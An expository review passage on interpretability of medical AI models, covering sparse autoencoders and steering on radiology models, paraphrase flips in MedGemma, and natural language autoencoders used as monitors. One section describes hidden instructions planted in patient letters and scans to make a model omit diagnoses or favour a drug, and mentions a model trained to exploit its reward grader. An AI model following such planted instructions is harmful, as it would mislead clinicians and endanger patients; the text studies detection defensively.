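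$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}) \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Here $x$ has 2,560 numbers and $f$ might have 16,384. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is one feature's direction, and $f_i$ is how active feature $i$ is. The function $\sigma$ sets a feature's value to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. With a threshold of 50, for example, 30 becomes 0 and 268 stays 268.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise

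$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_0$$

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is $\lambda$ times the number of active features. If activating one more feature would cut the error by 0.3 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the loss is lower without it. The loss does not guarantee that each feature will have a single meaning, which is what researchers hope for. Other designs penalise the sum of the activations instead of the number of active features, or keep only a fixed number of the largest activations.

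The features initially have numbers but no names. To describe a feature, researchers usually show a language model some passages where it is strongly active and some where it is inactive, and ask for a short description. They then give a language model the description and new passages, and ask it to predict where the feature is active. The description fits if the predictions are accurate.

Like information found by a probe, a well-named feature may have no effect on the answer. To find out, researchers add the feature's direction $d_i$ to the residual stream $h$ while the model runs:

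$$h' = h + \alpha\,d_i$$

In steering, a positive $\alpha$ strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. Researchers can also clamp a feature to zero by subtracting $f_i d_i$. Both methods leave the weights unchanged.

### Steering the reports of MAIRA-2

Microsoft's MAIRA-2 writes the findings section of a chest X-ray report. Besides the current X-ray, it can use a side view, the reason for the examination, and the patient's previous X-ray and report. Its language model has 7 billion parameters in 32 layers. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) ran the model on 158,555 examples from MIMIC-CXR and trained an autoencoder on the output of layer 15. The autoencoder turned each vector of 4,096 numbers into 16,384 features, of which an average of 256 were active.

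The training set had 34.7 million vectors, or about 219 per example. Each X-ray takes up 1,369 tokens, but the team kept only the last token's vector, so at most three vectors per example came from images. The features therefore mostly describe what happens inside MAIRA-2 as it processes text. They can still reflect the X-ray, because attention brings image information into the text tokens.

GPT-4o described each feature from 50 examples, and the team tested the description on up to 200 others. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of active examples correctly identified with the share of "active" predictions that were right. Only 288 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75, and 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5, which the team treats as chance. That baseline is lenient because, when half the examples are active, predicting "active" every time gives an F1 of 0.67, which is not far below 0.75.

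Some of the best descriptions are clearly clinical, such as the placement or removal of a chest tube, a raised diaphragm on one side, or a twisted or calcified aorta, but another is the use of the word "however". GPT-4o worked from text alone because Bouzid and colleagues doubted that it could read X-rays, so a feature for a visual pattern could easily have got a bad description. The 1.8% therefore measures the autoencoder and the naming method together, not how many of MAIRA-2's concepts a person could understand.

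The team also made a mistake in training. They used a Matryoshka autoencoder, which has to reconstruct $x$ several times, each time from a larger group of features:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j} \big\|x - \big(W^{dec}_{1:m_j}\, f(x)_{1:m_j} + b^{dec}\big)\big\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

Here $m_j$ is the number of features in group $j$, and the last term discourages features that never activate. A small first group should learn general concepts, and later features should learn the details. Bouzid and colleagues accidentally reversed the group sizes, which they think made the features slightly less interpretable.

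The steering test used 67 features with good descriptions, deliberately selected as likely to steer well. With $\alpha$ set to 10, the model generated reports for 7,906 validation studies, and GPT-4o compared each report with the original. For the most successful feature, 11.3% of reports changed only in the intended way. For a feature described as detecting pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), 27.4% changed in the intended way but also in other ways. Across all features, about 35% of reports didn't change.

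One feature, described as reporting findings without comparison to earlier images, worked as intended in the example the team printed, removing the comparisons and keeping the rest of the report. Another feature stood for notifying a doctor of the findings by telephone. When the team turned it up, the model did not mention a phone call but added two findings to the report, a small collapsed lung and fluid on the other side of the chest.

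Steering MAIRA-2 by a feature's name is too unreliable for clinical use. The team expected these features to work, and a falsely reported collapsed lung could lead to unnecessary treatment. Some of the apparent failures are harmless, however. If a report already describes fluid around both lungs, turning up the effusion feature should change nothing. If the original report says only that nothing has changed, a more detailed report counts as having unintended changes.

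### Choosing features by their effect

The features' names may be part of the problem. In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) chose features by measuring how removing each one changed the number of errors in a model's reports. They trained autoencoders on three radiology models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They then set each of about 500 candidate features per layer to zero, one at a time, had the model write reports on 100 validation X-rays, and counted the errors with GREEN, an automatic grader. The final system zeroes features whose removal had reduced errors and doubles those whose removal had increased them.

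They also avoided a common source of damage. Replacing an activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction adds the reconstruction error to the model. They instead decoded the features before and after the edit ($z$ and $z'$) and added only the difference:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\big(\text{decode}(z') - \text{decode}(z)\big)$$

The reconstruction error cancels out. These are the results for RadVLM, the 8B model, on 3,314 test X-rays.

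| Clinically significant errors | Original | Steered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| False findings | 5,305 | 6,417 | +1,112 |
| Missing findings | 7,888 | 7,234 | −654 |
| Wrong location | 1,040 | 1,208 | +168 |
| Wrong severity | 881 | 953 | +72 |
| False or missing comparisons | 265 | 202 | −63 |
| Total | 15,379 | 16,014 | +635 |

RadVLM made more errors, yet its GREEN score rose from 27.7 to 28.8. GREEN is roughly the number of correct findings divided by correct findings plus errors. A report with three correct findings and five errors would score 37.5%. If steering recovers one missed finding and adds two false ones, the report has four correct findings and six errors, and scores 40%.

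Nooralahzadeh and colleagues describe the change as more complete reporting with some repeated stock phrases. That description may be fair, since a missed finding is often worse than a false alarm. The same settings also reduced total errors by 713 on a second dataset. However, they present the method in their abstract as a way to reduce hallucination, but RadVLM's reports on the main test set contained 21% more invented findings.

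The 100 strongest helpful features in each of the three models affected similar types of error, with profiles that overlapped by 65 to 75%. For the 100 strongest harmful features, the overlap was only 41 to 58%. A list of harmful features from one open model is therefore a poor guide to another model, and probably an even poorer one to a large closed model.

### Why rewording a question changes MedGemma's answer

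In one test, MedGemma 4B answered yes to "Is there pleural effusion?" and no to "Is pleural fluid present?" about the same X-ray. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) introduces a benchmark to measure how often rewording a question changes a model's answer. The benchmark has 26,850 questions about chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam, with 92,856 paraphrases. GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases, and GPT-5-mini filtered out those that could change the right answer.

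Flip rates, which show how often a paraphrase changes a model's answer, ranged from about 3% to 37% across nine models. Measuring them requires only a model's outputs, so closed models could also be tested. On the 500 hardest questions, the flip rate was 19.3% for GPT-5-mini and 22.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

MedGemma 4B's flip rate depends on how flips are counted. It was 6.7% on the filtered MIMIC-CXR paraphrases. Counting a question as flipped if any of its paraphrases changed the answer gave a rate of 15.6% on a set of 4,407 questions, and 18.2% on questions about whether a finding is present.

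To find out why rewording a question flipped MedGemma's answer, researchers collected 158 clear cases and ran the model's layer 17 activations through an autoencoder with 16,384 features. Feature 3818 often changed a great deal between the two wordings. In an example about effusion, it went from 0 to 268, and the margin $\log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$ fell from 8.75 to −0.625, changing the answer from yes to no.

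They then removed the feature's change from the activations for the paraphrase:

$$x_{patched} = x_{para} - \big(f_{3818}^{para} - f_{3818}^{orig}\big)\,d_{3818}$$

On average, this recovered 44.8% of the lost margin, and it fully reversed 23 of the 158 flips. In 158 cases without a flip, it moved the margin by only 0.03. So the feature influences the answer, but in most cases something else contributes too.

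Finally, they clamped the feature to zero for every question. For comparison, they clamped an unrelated feature with similar activation, and rewrote each question as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" before giving it to the model.

| Method, on 4,407 MIMIC-CXR questions | Flip rate (%) | Accuracy (%) | Same answer with a blank image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 15.6 | 78.2 | 66.4 |
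| Clamp an unrelated feature | 15.4 | 78.1 | 66.3 |
| Clamp feature 3818 | 10.8 | 76.9 | 63.1 |
| Rewrite the question | 12.4 | 77.6 | 65.9 |
| Rewrite and clamp 3818 | 9.2 | 76.1 | 62.4 |

The last column shows whether a model depends on the X-ray, which matters because a model can be perfectly consistent without using the image. MedGemma 27B changed its answer on only 9.4% of the presence questions, but 85.0% of its answers stayed the same when a blank image replaced the X-ray. Clamping feature 3818 seems to have made the 4B model slightly more dependent on the image.

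The benefit of clamping may be smaller than it looks. The filtered benchmark has only 3,266 MIMIC-CXR questions, so the 4,407 used here probably include some with paraphrases that the filter later removed. Some of the answers counted as "flips" may therefore have been correct, because the paraphrase had changed the meaning of the question.

Rewriting the question is the more practical fix because it works through any text API. Its limited success is surprising, since two wordings that become the same question should get the same answer, and the rewriting tool identified the finding in 88% of cases. The tool may often have identified the finding in only one wording of a pair.

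### Does a borrowed autoencoder fit MedGemma?

Sadanandan and Behzadan downloaded an autoencoder that Google had made for a general-purpose Gemma model. The main text of *PSF-Med* names Gemma 2 as the base of both MedGemma and the autoencoder, but the appendix identifies the download as gemma-scope-2-4b-it. According to its model card, Google trained this autoencoder on the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B. The "2" in its name is the version of the autoencoder collection. Google also built MedGemma 1 on Gemma 3, so MedGemma and the autoencoder do share a base, and the mistake is in the paper's description rather than the experiment.

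Using Gemma's feature list for MedGemma assumes that medical training left the feature directions roughly unchanged. If the direction for feature 3818 shifted, that feature might mean something slightly different in MedGemma. The list may also lack features for any new concepts created by medical training.

In a companion paper, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, checked the fit on 100 medical and 100 general prompts. They used

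$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}(x, \hat{x})}{\text{Var}(x)}$$

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction. It was 0.997 for both sets. That is an excellent fit for text, but the check used text prompts and the flips happened with an X-ray in the input. Google also trained the autoencoder on text. The missing 0.3% could include image information that matters for a diagnosis. A better check would be to replace MedGemma's activations with the reconstructions while it answers questions about X-rays, and count how many answers change.

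The patching result doesn't depend on the fit, because subtracting the direction changed MedGemma's answers. The feature's meaning is much less clear. *PSF-Med* interprets it as formal wording and reports an activation of 0 to 50 for "Does this show X?" The companion paper reports 296 for "Does this show pneumothorax?" and concludes that the feature separates questions about whether a finding is present from questions about ruling it out. Neither interpretation explains why "Is there pleural effusion?" and "Is there evidence of mass?" scored 0 while the more casual "Can you see a tumor?" scored 140.

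### Autoencoders on image encoders

Other teams have trained autoencoders on the part of the model that processes the image. *MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) expanded the 512 numbers that MedCLIP produces for a chest X-ray into 8,192 features. MedGemma described each feature based on the X-rays that activated it most, then predicted which other X-rays would activate it. For 21 distinct descriptions, such as fluid around the right lung, the predictions were right more than 70% of the time. Only two of MedCLIP's original numbers reached that accuracy.

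In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), Wesp, Holland and colleagues used 909,873 CT and MRI slices with a medical encoder, BiomedParse, and a general one, DINOv3. MedGemma 27B described 100 features from each encoder. In a test with five descriptions to choose from, it picked the right one for 70 BiomedParse features and 83 DINOv3 features. The scans covered normal anatomy, so the study can't show whether the features would separate a tumour from healthy tissue.

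As a control, the team also trained an autoencoder on a BiomedParse network with random weights. Its $R^2$ still reached 0.915. When the team used the autoencoder's features to classify anatomy, the AUROC was at most 0.651, against 0.907 for the trained encoder's original vectors. So a high $R^2$, including the 0.997 for MedGemma, doesn't show that an autoencoder's features are meaningful.

Both teams needed only the encoders' output vectors, so outsiders could train similar autoencoders on a closed encoder if a company offered its image embeddings through an API.

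### Why large medical models have few autoencoders

The medical language models in these studies have at most about 8 billion parameters, although larger ones are available for download. One reason is that autoencoders for larger models take more computing resources. MAIRA-2's autoencoder has about 134 million weights for a single layer, and its training vectors would fill about 284 GB at 16-bit precision. If the ratio of features to vector length stayed the same, a model with vectors twice as long would need four times as many autoencoder weights per layer.

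Naming the features adds to the cost. GPT-4o judged up to 200 test examples for each of 16,299 features, which makes as many as 3.3 million judgements. An autoencoder with four times as many features reconstructed MAIRA-2's activations better, but Bouzid and colleagues chose the smaller one partly to limit the cost of GPT-4o calls.

Still, a small experiment is affordable. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues trained RadVLM's autoencoders on only 3,000 X-ray studies. Weak results are probably as important a reason, since few teams will pay to scale up a method whose benefits are uncertain. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the Google DeepMind team that built the collection says it has given fundamental research on such tools a lower priority.

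Medical researchers often depend on what developers of general-purpose models release. Google's collection covers Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so a team could try using part of it on MedGemma 27B. The collection doesn't cover Gemma 4, the base of MedGemma 2.

### How far to trust a feature

McDougall and colleagues write that researchers have no agreed measure of a good autoencoder. The features an autoencoder finds depend partly on choices such as its size, and one with more features may split a single concept into several. Among the 61 MAIRA-2 features with the best descriptions, Bouzid and colleagues found seven apparent repeats, including two for a raised diaphragm. A researcher who clamps only one of the two may wrongly conclude that the concept has no effect, because the other is still active. Feature numbers can also change when someone retrains the autoencoder, so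 another team might not find a "feature 3818".

The strongest evidence for a feature is an intervention that works when the same change to unrelated features doesn't. Feature 3818 passes that test, but finding it didn't show the team the best place for a repair. In the companion paper, Sadanandan and Behzadan fine-tuned small sets of added weights to make MedGemma's answers more consistent. Fine-tuning in layers 15 to 19, around the feature, cut the average difference in margin between two wordings by 80%, while fine-tuning in layers 0 to 10 cut it by 86%.

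## Reading activations as text to detect hidden instructions

Researchers who use a sparse autoencoder have to name thousands of numbered features, and many of the names are unreliable. A natural language autoencoder instead turns an activation directly into a few sentences of English. Hauke and colleagues used one to look for instructions that someone has hidden in a patient's letter or scan to change what a clinical model writes about it.

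Such attacks are possible because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of input and has no formal way to tell them apart. An instruction to leave out a diagnosis can produce a fluent summary that gives the reader no reason to worry. Hauke and colleagues tested whether a monitor could find signs of the manipulation in the model's activations when the answer looked normal.

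### From an activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic. It uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation $h$, in the place where a prompt would normally have the vector for a word, and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor, a copy cut off after the layer that produced the activation, reads $z$ and tries to rebuild $h$ from the words alone. Training minimises the average squared error:

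$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\|h - AR(z)\|_2^2\big]$$

Here $AV$ is the verbaliser and $AR$ is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training favours the ones that let the reconstructor get closest to $h$.

This formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. During the main training, they penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from the style of those summaries.

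They measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is the same as the $R^2$ that Sadanandan and Behzadan used for their sparse autoencoder. For Gemma 3 27B, FVE rose from 0.38 to 0.71 during the main training, which left 29% of the error from always guessing the average.

### Fifty letters and nineteen images

Hauke and colleagues tested Gemma 3 27B on 50 discharge letters from MIMIC and 19 medical images, including CT scans, ultrasound and tissue slides. In one task the model summarised the main conditions, and in the other it recommended a treatment for high blood pressure. The hidden instructions were meant to make it omit diagnoses in the first task and favour a particular drug in the second. The team tested two versions of each instruction and a clean copy of every case.

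After the model answered, the team ran the input and the answer through it again and saved the activation at layer 41 of 62 for every token of the answer. They used a verbaliser released by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to describe each activation in words, then joined the descriptions together. A second language model, gpt-oss-120b, read either the descriptions or the answer, without being told which, and judged whether there was evidence of a hidden instruction.

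The judge never saw the letter or the image. A monitor that reads the original input also reads the planted instruction and might follow it. Withholding the input reduces this risk but may not remove it, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of activations sometimes quote the input word for word.

In this table, each pair of numbers gives the results for the two versions of the instruction.

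| Aim of the instruction | Cases | Flagged from activations | Flagged from answers | False alarms on clean cases (activations, answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omit diagnoses | 50 letters | 49 and 45 | 2 and 1 | 1, 0 |
| Omit diagnoses | 19 images | 18 and 15 | 4 and 6 | 0, 0 |
| Favour a drug | 50 letters | 39 and 7 | 12 and 0 | 1, 2 |
| Favour a drug | 19 images | 18 and 15 | 10 and 4 | 1, 1 |

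The judge did better with the activations than with the answer in all eight comparisons. In the first, it flagged 47 letters from the activations but not from the answer, and none the other way around. If the two sources were equally informative, each of those letters would be like a coin toss, and the probability of all 47 landing on the same side would be $2 \times 0.5^{47}$, or about $1.4 \times 10^{-14}$.

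One of the letters was about a patient with kidney cancer. Gemma's summary of the clean copy named the cancer, while its summary of the altered copy gave general reassurance. The descriptions of the altered run included the phrase "affirming positive, reassuring language throughout", which was enough for the judge to flag the run.

The instruction to favour a drug was easier to notice in the answers, partly because the model sometimes cited the instruction as its reason. Some of the unflagged answers also showed little sign of the instruction. In one image condition, only 9 of the 19 answers recommended the main drug that the instruction promoted, yet the judge flagged 15 cases from the activations, so the activations can apparently reveal an attempt to promote the drug even when it fails.

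### What the comparison leaves out

Hiding the input from the judge makes the answers look less useful than they would be in a hospital. A doctor with the letter could see that the summary doesn't mention the cancer, and so could a program that compares the two texts. That check also works with a closed model, but Hauke and colleagues didn't include it, so their results show that the activations reveal more than the answer alone. A monitor that can safely read the letter might do as well without access to activations.

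The false alarm rate is also uncertain. One false alarm in 50 clean letters is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. Even a 2% rate would be a burden if attacks are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of a hospital's 10,000 letters contain a hidden instruction. A monitor that catches 98% of those and raises false alarms on 2% of the rest would flag about 210 letters, of which about 10 would be real attacks.

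The clean cases contained no added instructions. Hospitals have good reasons to tell a model to write in a reassuring tone or to prefer drugs on their approved list, and the judge might flag those instructions too. The judge's prompt described the kinds of manipulation to look for, including omission and promotion. The team could add another kind by writing one more clause, which is easier than collecting examples to train a new probe, but the detection rates apply only to the kinds of attack the prompt covered.

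Two physicians checked the judge's reading by rating 234 of the answers, also without seeing the input. They agreed with each other on 93.6% and with the judge on about 82%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.78 between the physicians but only 0.36 and 0.26 between each of them and the judge. Hauke and colleagues attribute the low values to how few answers deserved a flag, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the physicians reached 0.78 with each other on the same answers.

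The disagreement was mostly about images with the drug instruction. The physicians flagged an average of 87% and 74% of the answers in the two versions, while the judge flagged 53% and 21%. When the judge read descriptions of the activations instead, it flagged 95% and 79%, which was not significantly more than the physicians flagged from the answers. So physicians could have caught most of these cases without access to the model's internals. They flagged almost none of the answers that omitted diagnoses, which supports the study's main result. No physician checked the descriptions of the activations, so those detection rates depend entirely on the automated judge.

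### Concern before refusal

In a second experiment, Hauke and colleagues tested Gemma with 20 openly harmful clinical requests (for example, to fabricate trial data or withhold information from patients) and 20 harmless questions. This time the verbaliser also described the activations for the tokens of the request, and the judge labelled each token as neutral, safety concern or refusal.

Gemma refused 14 of the harmful requests and complied with 6. While it was reading the requests, safety concern appeared in the descriptions for 11 of the 14 it later refused and for none of the harmless questions. But concern also appeared for the 6 it complied with. Refusal language was a better guide to what the model would do. It appeared for only 5 of the 14 refused requests during reading, but once the model was writing its answer, it appeared for all 14 and for none of the 6 it complied with.

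Recognising a request as harmful and refusing it therefore seem to be separate steps in Gemma. This fits what Basu and colleagues found earlier, that a probe could detect dangerous patient cases that the model failed to act on.

The early signs of concern may instead come from the verbaliser, which started as a copy of Gemma with the same safety training. Given an activation about faking trial data, it might add that this is harmful even if the activation contained only the topic. Researchers could test this by building a verbaliser from the pretrained Gemma, which hasn't been trained to refuse requests, and checking whether the concern still appears.

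An early signal could let a hospital stop a request before the model writes anything. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) identifies the same advantage for probes that detect hallucinations. In its tests of models above 410 million parameters, the model's output confidence detected errors about as well as a probe or better, so the probe was mainly useful where a warning had to come before the answer. For openly harmful requests like these, however, a filter that reads the request may flag them just as early and use much less compute.

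### The same test on Llama

Hauke and colleagues repeated the letter experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, which can't read images. The result held for omitted diagnoses. In the two versions, the judge flagged 49 and 50 of the 50 letters from the activations, compared with 13 and 0 from the answers.

The drug result was much weaker. Using the activations, the judge flagged 17 letters in one version, 6 in the other, and 6 of the clean letters. In the second version, the monitor did no better than its false alarm rate of 12%, which was six times Gemma's rate on the same task.

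Hauke and colleagues conclude that in this version the instruction leaves no detectable internal trace in Llama. The evidence does not support so broad a conclusion, because the experiment tested only one verbaliser on one layer. A trace could exist in another layer, or in the tested layer without appearing in the verbaliser's text.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of layer matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Those flaws appeared in the output of verbalisers for a layer just before the middle of the model, but not in the output of verbalisers for a layer two-thirds of the way through. Hauke and colleagues read activations from both Gemma and Llama at about two-thirds of the models' depth.

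The two verbalisers may also differ in quality. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to predict from the descriptions alone whether the original model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. Its macro-F1 score was 84.1 out of 100 with Gemma's verbaliser and 65.1 with Llama's. So the weaker drug result could come from Llama itself or from its verbaliser.

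A probe could help separate these explanations. If a probe trained on Llama's layer 53 could distinguish letters with the drug instruction from clean ones, the information would be present in that layer but missing from the verbaliser's output. If the probe failed, the team could try other layers.

The omission result held in two model families, so for now it is a reasonable hypothesis about other models, including closed ones. The same is not true of the drug detection rates, so a provider that wanted to use this monitor would have to measure them again on its own model, with its own verbaliser.

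### How far to trust the descriptions

Calling the verbalisers' descriptions the model's "thoughts", as Hauke and colleagues and Anthropic's announcement of the method do, overstates their accuracy. Lek and colleagues compared the released verbalisers' claims with the text the models had been reading. For both Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, the text contradicted or failed to support about 76% of the claims. The descriptions still contained a lot of information. A language model that saw only a description picked the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 98% of the time.

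Training can produce this combination because it rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, whether or not they are true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* showed this by starting an autoencoder for Qwen2.5 7B on false statements instead of sensible summaries. The autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that the description identifies the activation, much as a hospital number identifies a patient without describing their illness.

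The monitor can work despite these errors because it doesn't depend on any single claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about details, and that claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. An instruction to omit diagnoses changes the tone of the whole summary, so the judge has many chances to detect it. A drug name is a detail that affects fewer tokens, which may partly explain the weaker drug results. The low false alarm rate on Gemma's clean cases shows that its verbaliser doesn't often produce false signs of manipulation.

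The descriptions are much less reliable for working out what a hidden instruction changed than for detecting one, so someone still has to read any letter the monitor flags. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports that verbalisers, the models that write these descriptions, can make up patient names when reading activations from clinical summaries. It proposes a training method that makes this much rarer.

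A verbaliser may also draw on its own knowledge. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) gave verbalisers activations from a model that had processed a country's name, then asked questions such as which currency the country uses. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best verbaliser was right 64% of the time, and the same model did equally well when given only the original text. When a verbaliser knew facts that the model producing the activations didn't, it often answered from its own knowledge.

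They tested older methods than the natural language autoencoder, but the same problem could arise here. It matters less for detecting a planted instruction, since the monitor only needs to detect that the instruction was in the input. It is more serious for the refusal experiment, where the claim is about what Gemma itself recognised.

A mention of an instruction also doesn't prove that the instruction changed the answer. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to see when the hint caused the answer. A probe could detect this from the activations of Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B, but the verbalisers' descriptions never mentioned the hint.

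Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a similar test on Qwen3 8B. They gave the verbaliser access to activations from 28 layers and information from earlier tokens, and rewarded accurate claims. These changes improved results on most of their other tests but not on this one. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï's probe is evidence against this explanation for the two models he tested.

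Denamganaï also compared monitors that read the descriptions with ones that read the whole conversation. Each had to pick a true account of the conversation from a set of similar false ones. A language model closed 92 to 100% of the gap between uninformed guessing and a perfect score when it read the conversation, but only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma when it read the descriptions. This is another reason to compare a summary with the original letter whenever that is safe.

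### Who can run the monitor

The monitor uses a lot of compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that a verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so an answer of 200 tokens could require 100,000 tokens of description. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of descriptions by averaging the activations of up to 256 neighbouring tokens and describing the average. This worked well for fabricated information spread across a passage, but it blurred information concentrated in a few tokens. A hospital could also run a probe that needs little compute on every letter and use the verbaliser only on the letters the probe flags.

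A team also needs a verbaliser that fits its model. *NLA Models*, the collection kitft released with the original paper, has verbalisers for one layer each of Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. None of these is a medical model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw verbalisers transfer well between differently fine-tuned versions of a model, though they did not study this carefully, so the Gemma 3 27B verbaliser may work on MedGemma 27B, which is a fine-tuned version of Gemma 3 27B. A team could test this by repeating the experiment with MedGemma. The collection has no verbaliser for Gemma 4, the base of MedGemma 2. A well-equipped university group could train a verbaliser for a model the size of Gemma 3 27B. The main training stage for that model's verbaliser took a day and a half on 16 data-centre GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours.

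Using a verbaliser from another model family is harder. When Li and colleagues used Ministral 8B to read activations from Llama, accuracy on the currency questions fell from 79% to zero. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) proposes a shared verbaliser for several models, which could remove the need to train one for each, but researchers would still need access to each model's activations.

A hospital that uses a closed model can't get the model's activations, and token probabilities or image embeddings wouldn't replace them. The hospital depends on the provider to train a verbaliser, run it on the hospital's cases and report the results.

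The hospital does have the letters, so it could run each one through Gemma on its own server, check Gemma's activations for signs of a hidden instruction, and send only the unflagged letters to the closed model. This would catch some planted instructions, but it would miss any that influence the closed model without leaving a readable trace in Gemma. The difference between Gemma and Llama on the drug task suggests that such cases exist.

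## Comparing model sizes with the open families

A hospital that screens letters with Gemma before sending them to a closed model assumes that small and large models react to the same hidden instructions. Much of the research on medical models' internals depends on a similar assumption, because researchers mostly study models of up to about 30 billion parameters and want to know about larger ones. They can test part of this assumption by comparing several sizes of the same open model.

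### What a clean comparison needs

In a scaling study, researchers train models that differ in one respect, usually size or amount of training data, and measure how the results change. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) summarises earlier work on general language models, whose performance improved along a smooth curve as developers added parameters, data and computing power. A common formula for such a curve is

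$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the model's average error in predicting the next token, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the error that would remain however large the model and its training data became. Researchers estimate $E$ and the other constants from the results.

Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so training an 8B model on four trillion tokens takes about as much computation as training a 32B model on one trillion. Someone who sees only the two models' scores can't tell how much size and data each contributed. In one well-known case, a 70B model beat much larger ones after its developers trained it on about four times as much data.

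A controlled study of size in medical models would need several sizes trained on the same images and text, through the same stages, with the same image encoder and a known amount of computing power. Closed models don't allow this, because a provider may sell a cheaper and a more expensive version, but outsiders don't know how much larger the expensive one is or whether both had the same training data. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) excludes closed models from its size comparison for this reason. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025), a test of 25 models on medical images, lists sizes only for the open ones.

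The effect of data is easier to isolate, because a developer can train the same model on part of its dataset. *Towards Real-World Ultrasound Understanding* (2026) did this with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of about 1.5 million samples. Even at 25%, the model's reports scored well on similarity to real reports, but their clinical accuracy was much lower and was still rising at 100%. *Lingshu* (2025) reports that average accuracy on seven medical tests rose from 52% to 62% as the training data grew from none to the full set. Scores on two of the image tests, SLAKE and PathVQA, levelled off earlier than scores on the specialist questions of MedXpertQA.

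### The Sage-Med evaluation

In November 2026 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published *Sage-Med*, which compares the lab's new medical model, Sage-Med-Preview, with 77 others, 68 open and nine closed. The comparison covers 238 clinical tasks, though some of the newest closed models were tested on only some of them.

The laboratory compared the smallest and largest members of 10 series of open models. The largest scored 9.90 points higher on understanding medical text and 12.37 points higher on reasoning about it, but only 4.34 points higher on understanding images. The image gain was 5.96 points for the five general series and 2.73 for the five medical ones.

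Med-PaLM M showed a similar pattern, and its developers suspected the image encoder was the cause. If the developers of these open families also enlarged the language model much more than the encoder, a weakness in how a small model's encoder handles X-rays is more likely than a gap in its medical knowledge to persist in a larger model from the same family.

The series cover different ranges of model size, about two doublings from 7B to 32B and almost seven from 2B to 235B, so the 4.34 points aren't a rate of improvement. The laboratory says that working out scaling laws for medical models would take experiments at several sizes and compute budgets.

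The evaluation also compared 22 medical models with 29 general ones on 45 public benchmarks. On average, the medical models did worse on 43 of them. These averages mix models of very different sizes and ages, so the comparisons between individual models are more informative.

| Medical model | Average (%) | General model | Average (%) | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hulu-Med-235B-A22B | 59.84 | GPT-6.2-Sol (closed) | 71.49 | 45 |
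| Hulu-Med-235B-A22B | 60.02 | GPT-5.4 (closed) | 61.47 | 44 |
| Hulu-Med-30B-A3B | 56.17 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 58.18 | 45 |
| ClinFusion-32B | 57.34 | Qwen3-VL-32B | 53.85 | 43 |

The "A22B" in Hulu-Med-235B-A22B means that the model uses 22 billion parameters for each token. It had the highest average of the 22 medical models, but it beat OpenAI's GPT-6.2-Sol on only seven benchmarks. Its average was 11.65 points lower than GPT-6.2-Sol's, and about 1.3 of those points come from a single test, MedSG-Bench, in which a model has to draw a box around a finding. GPT-6.2-Sol scored 64.25% on that test, and no medical model in this group scored above 5.65%.

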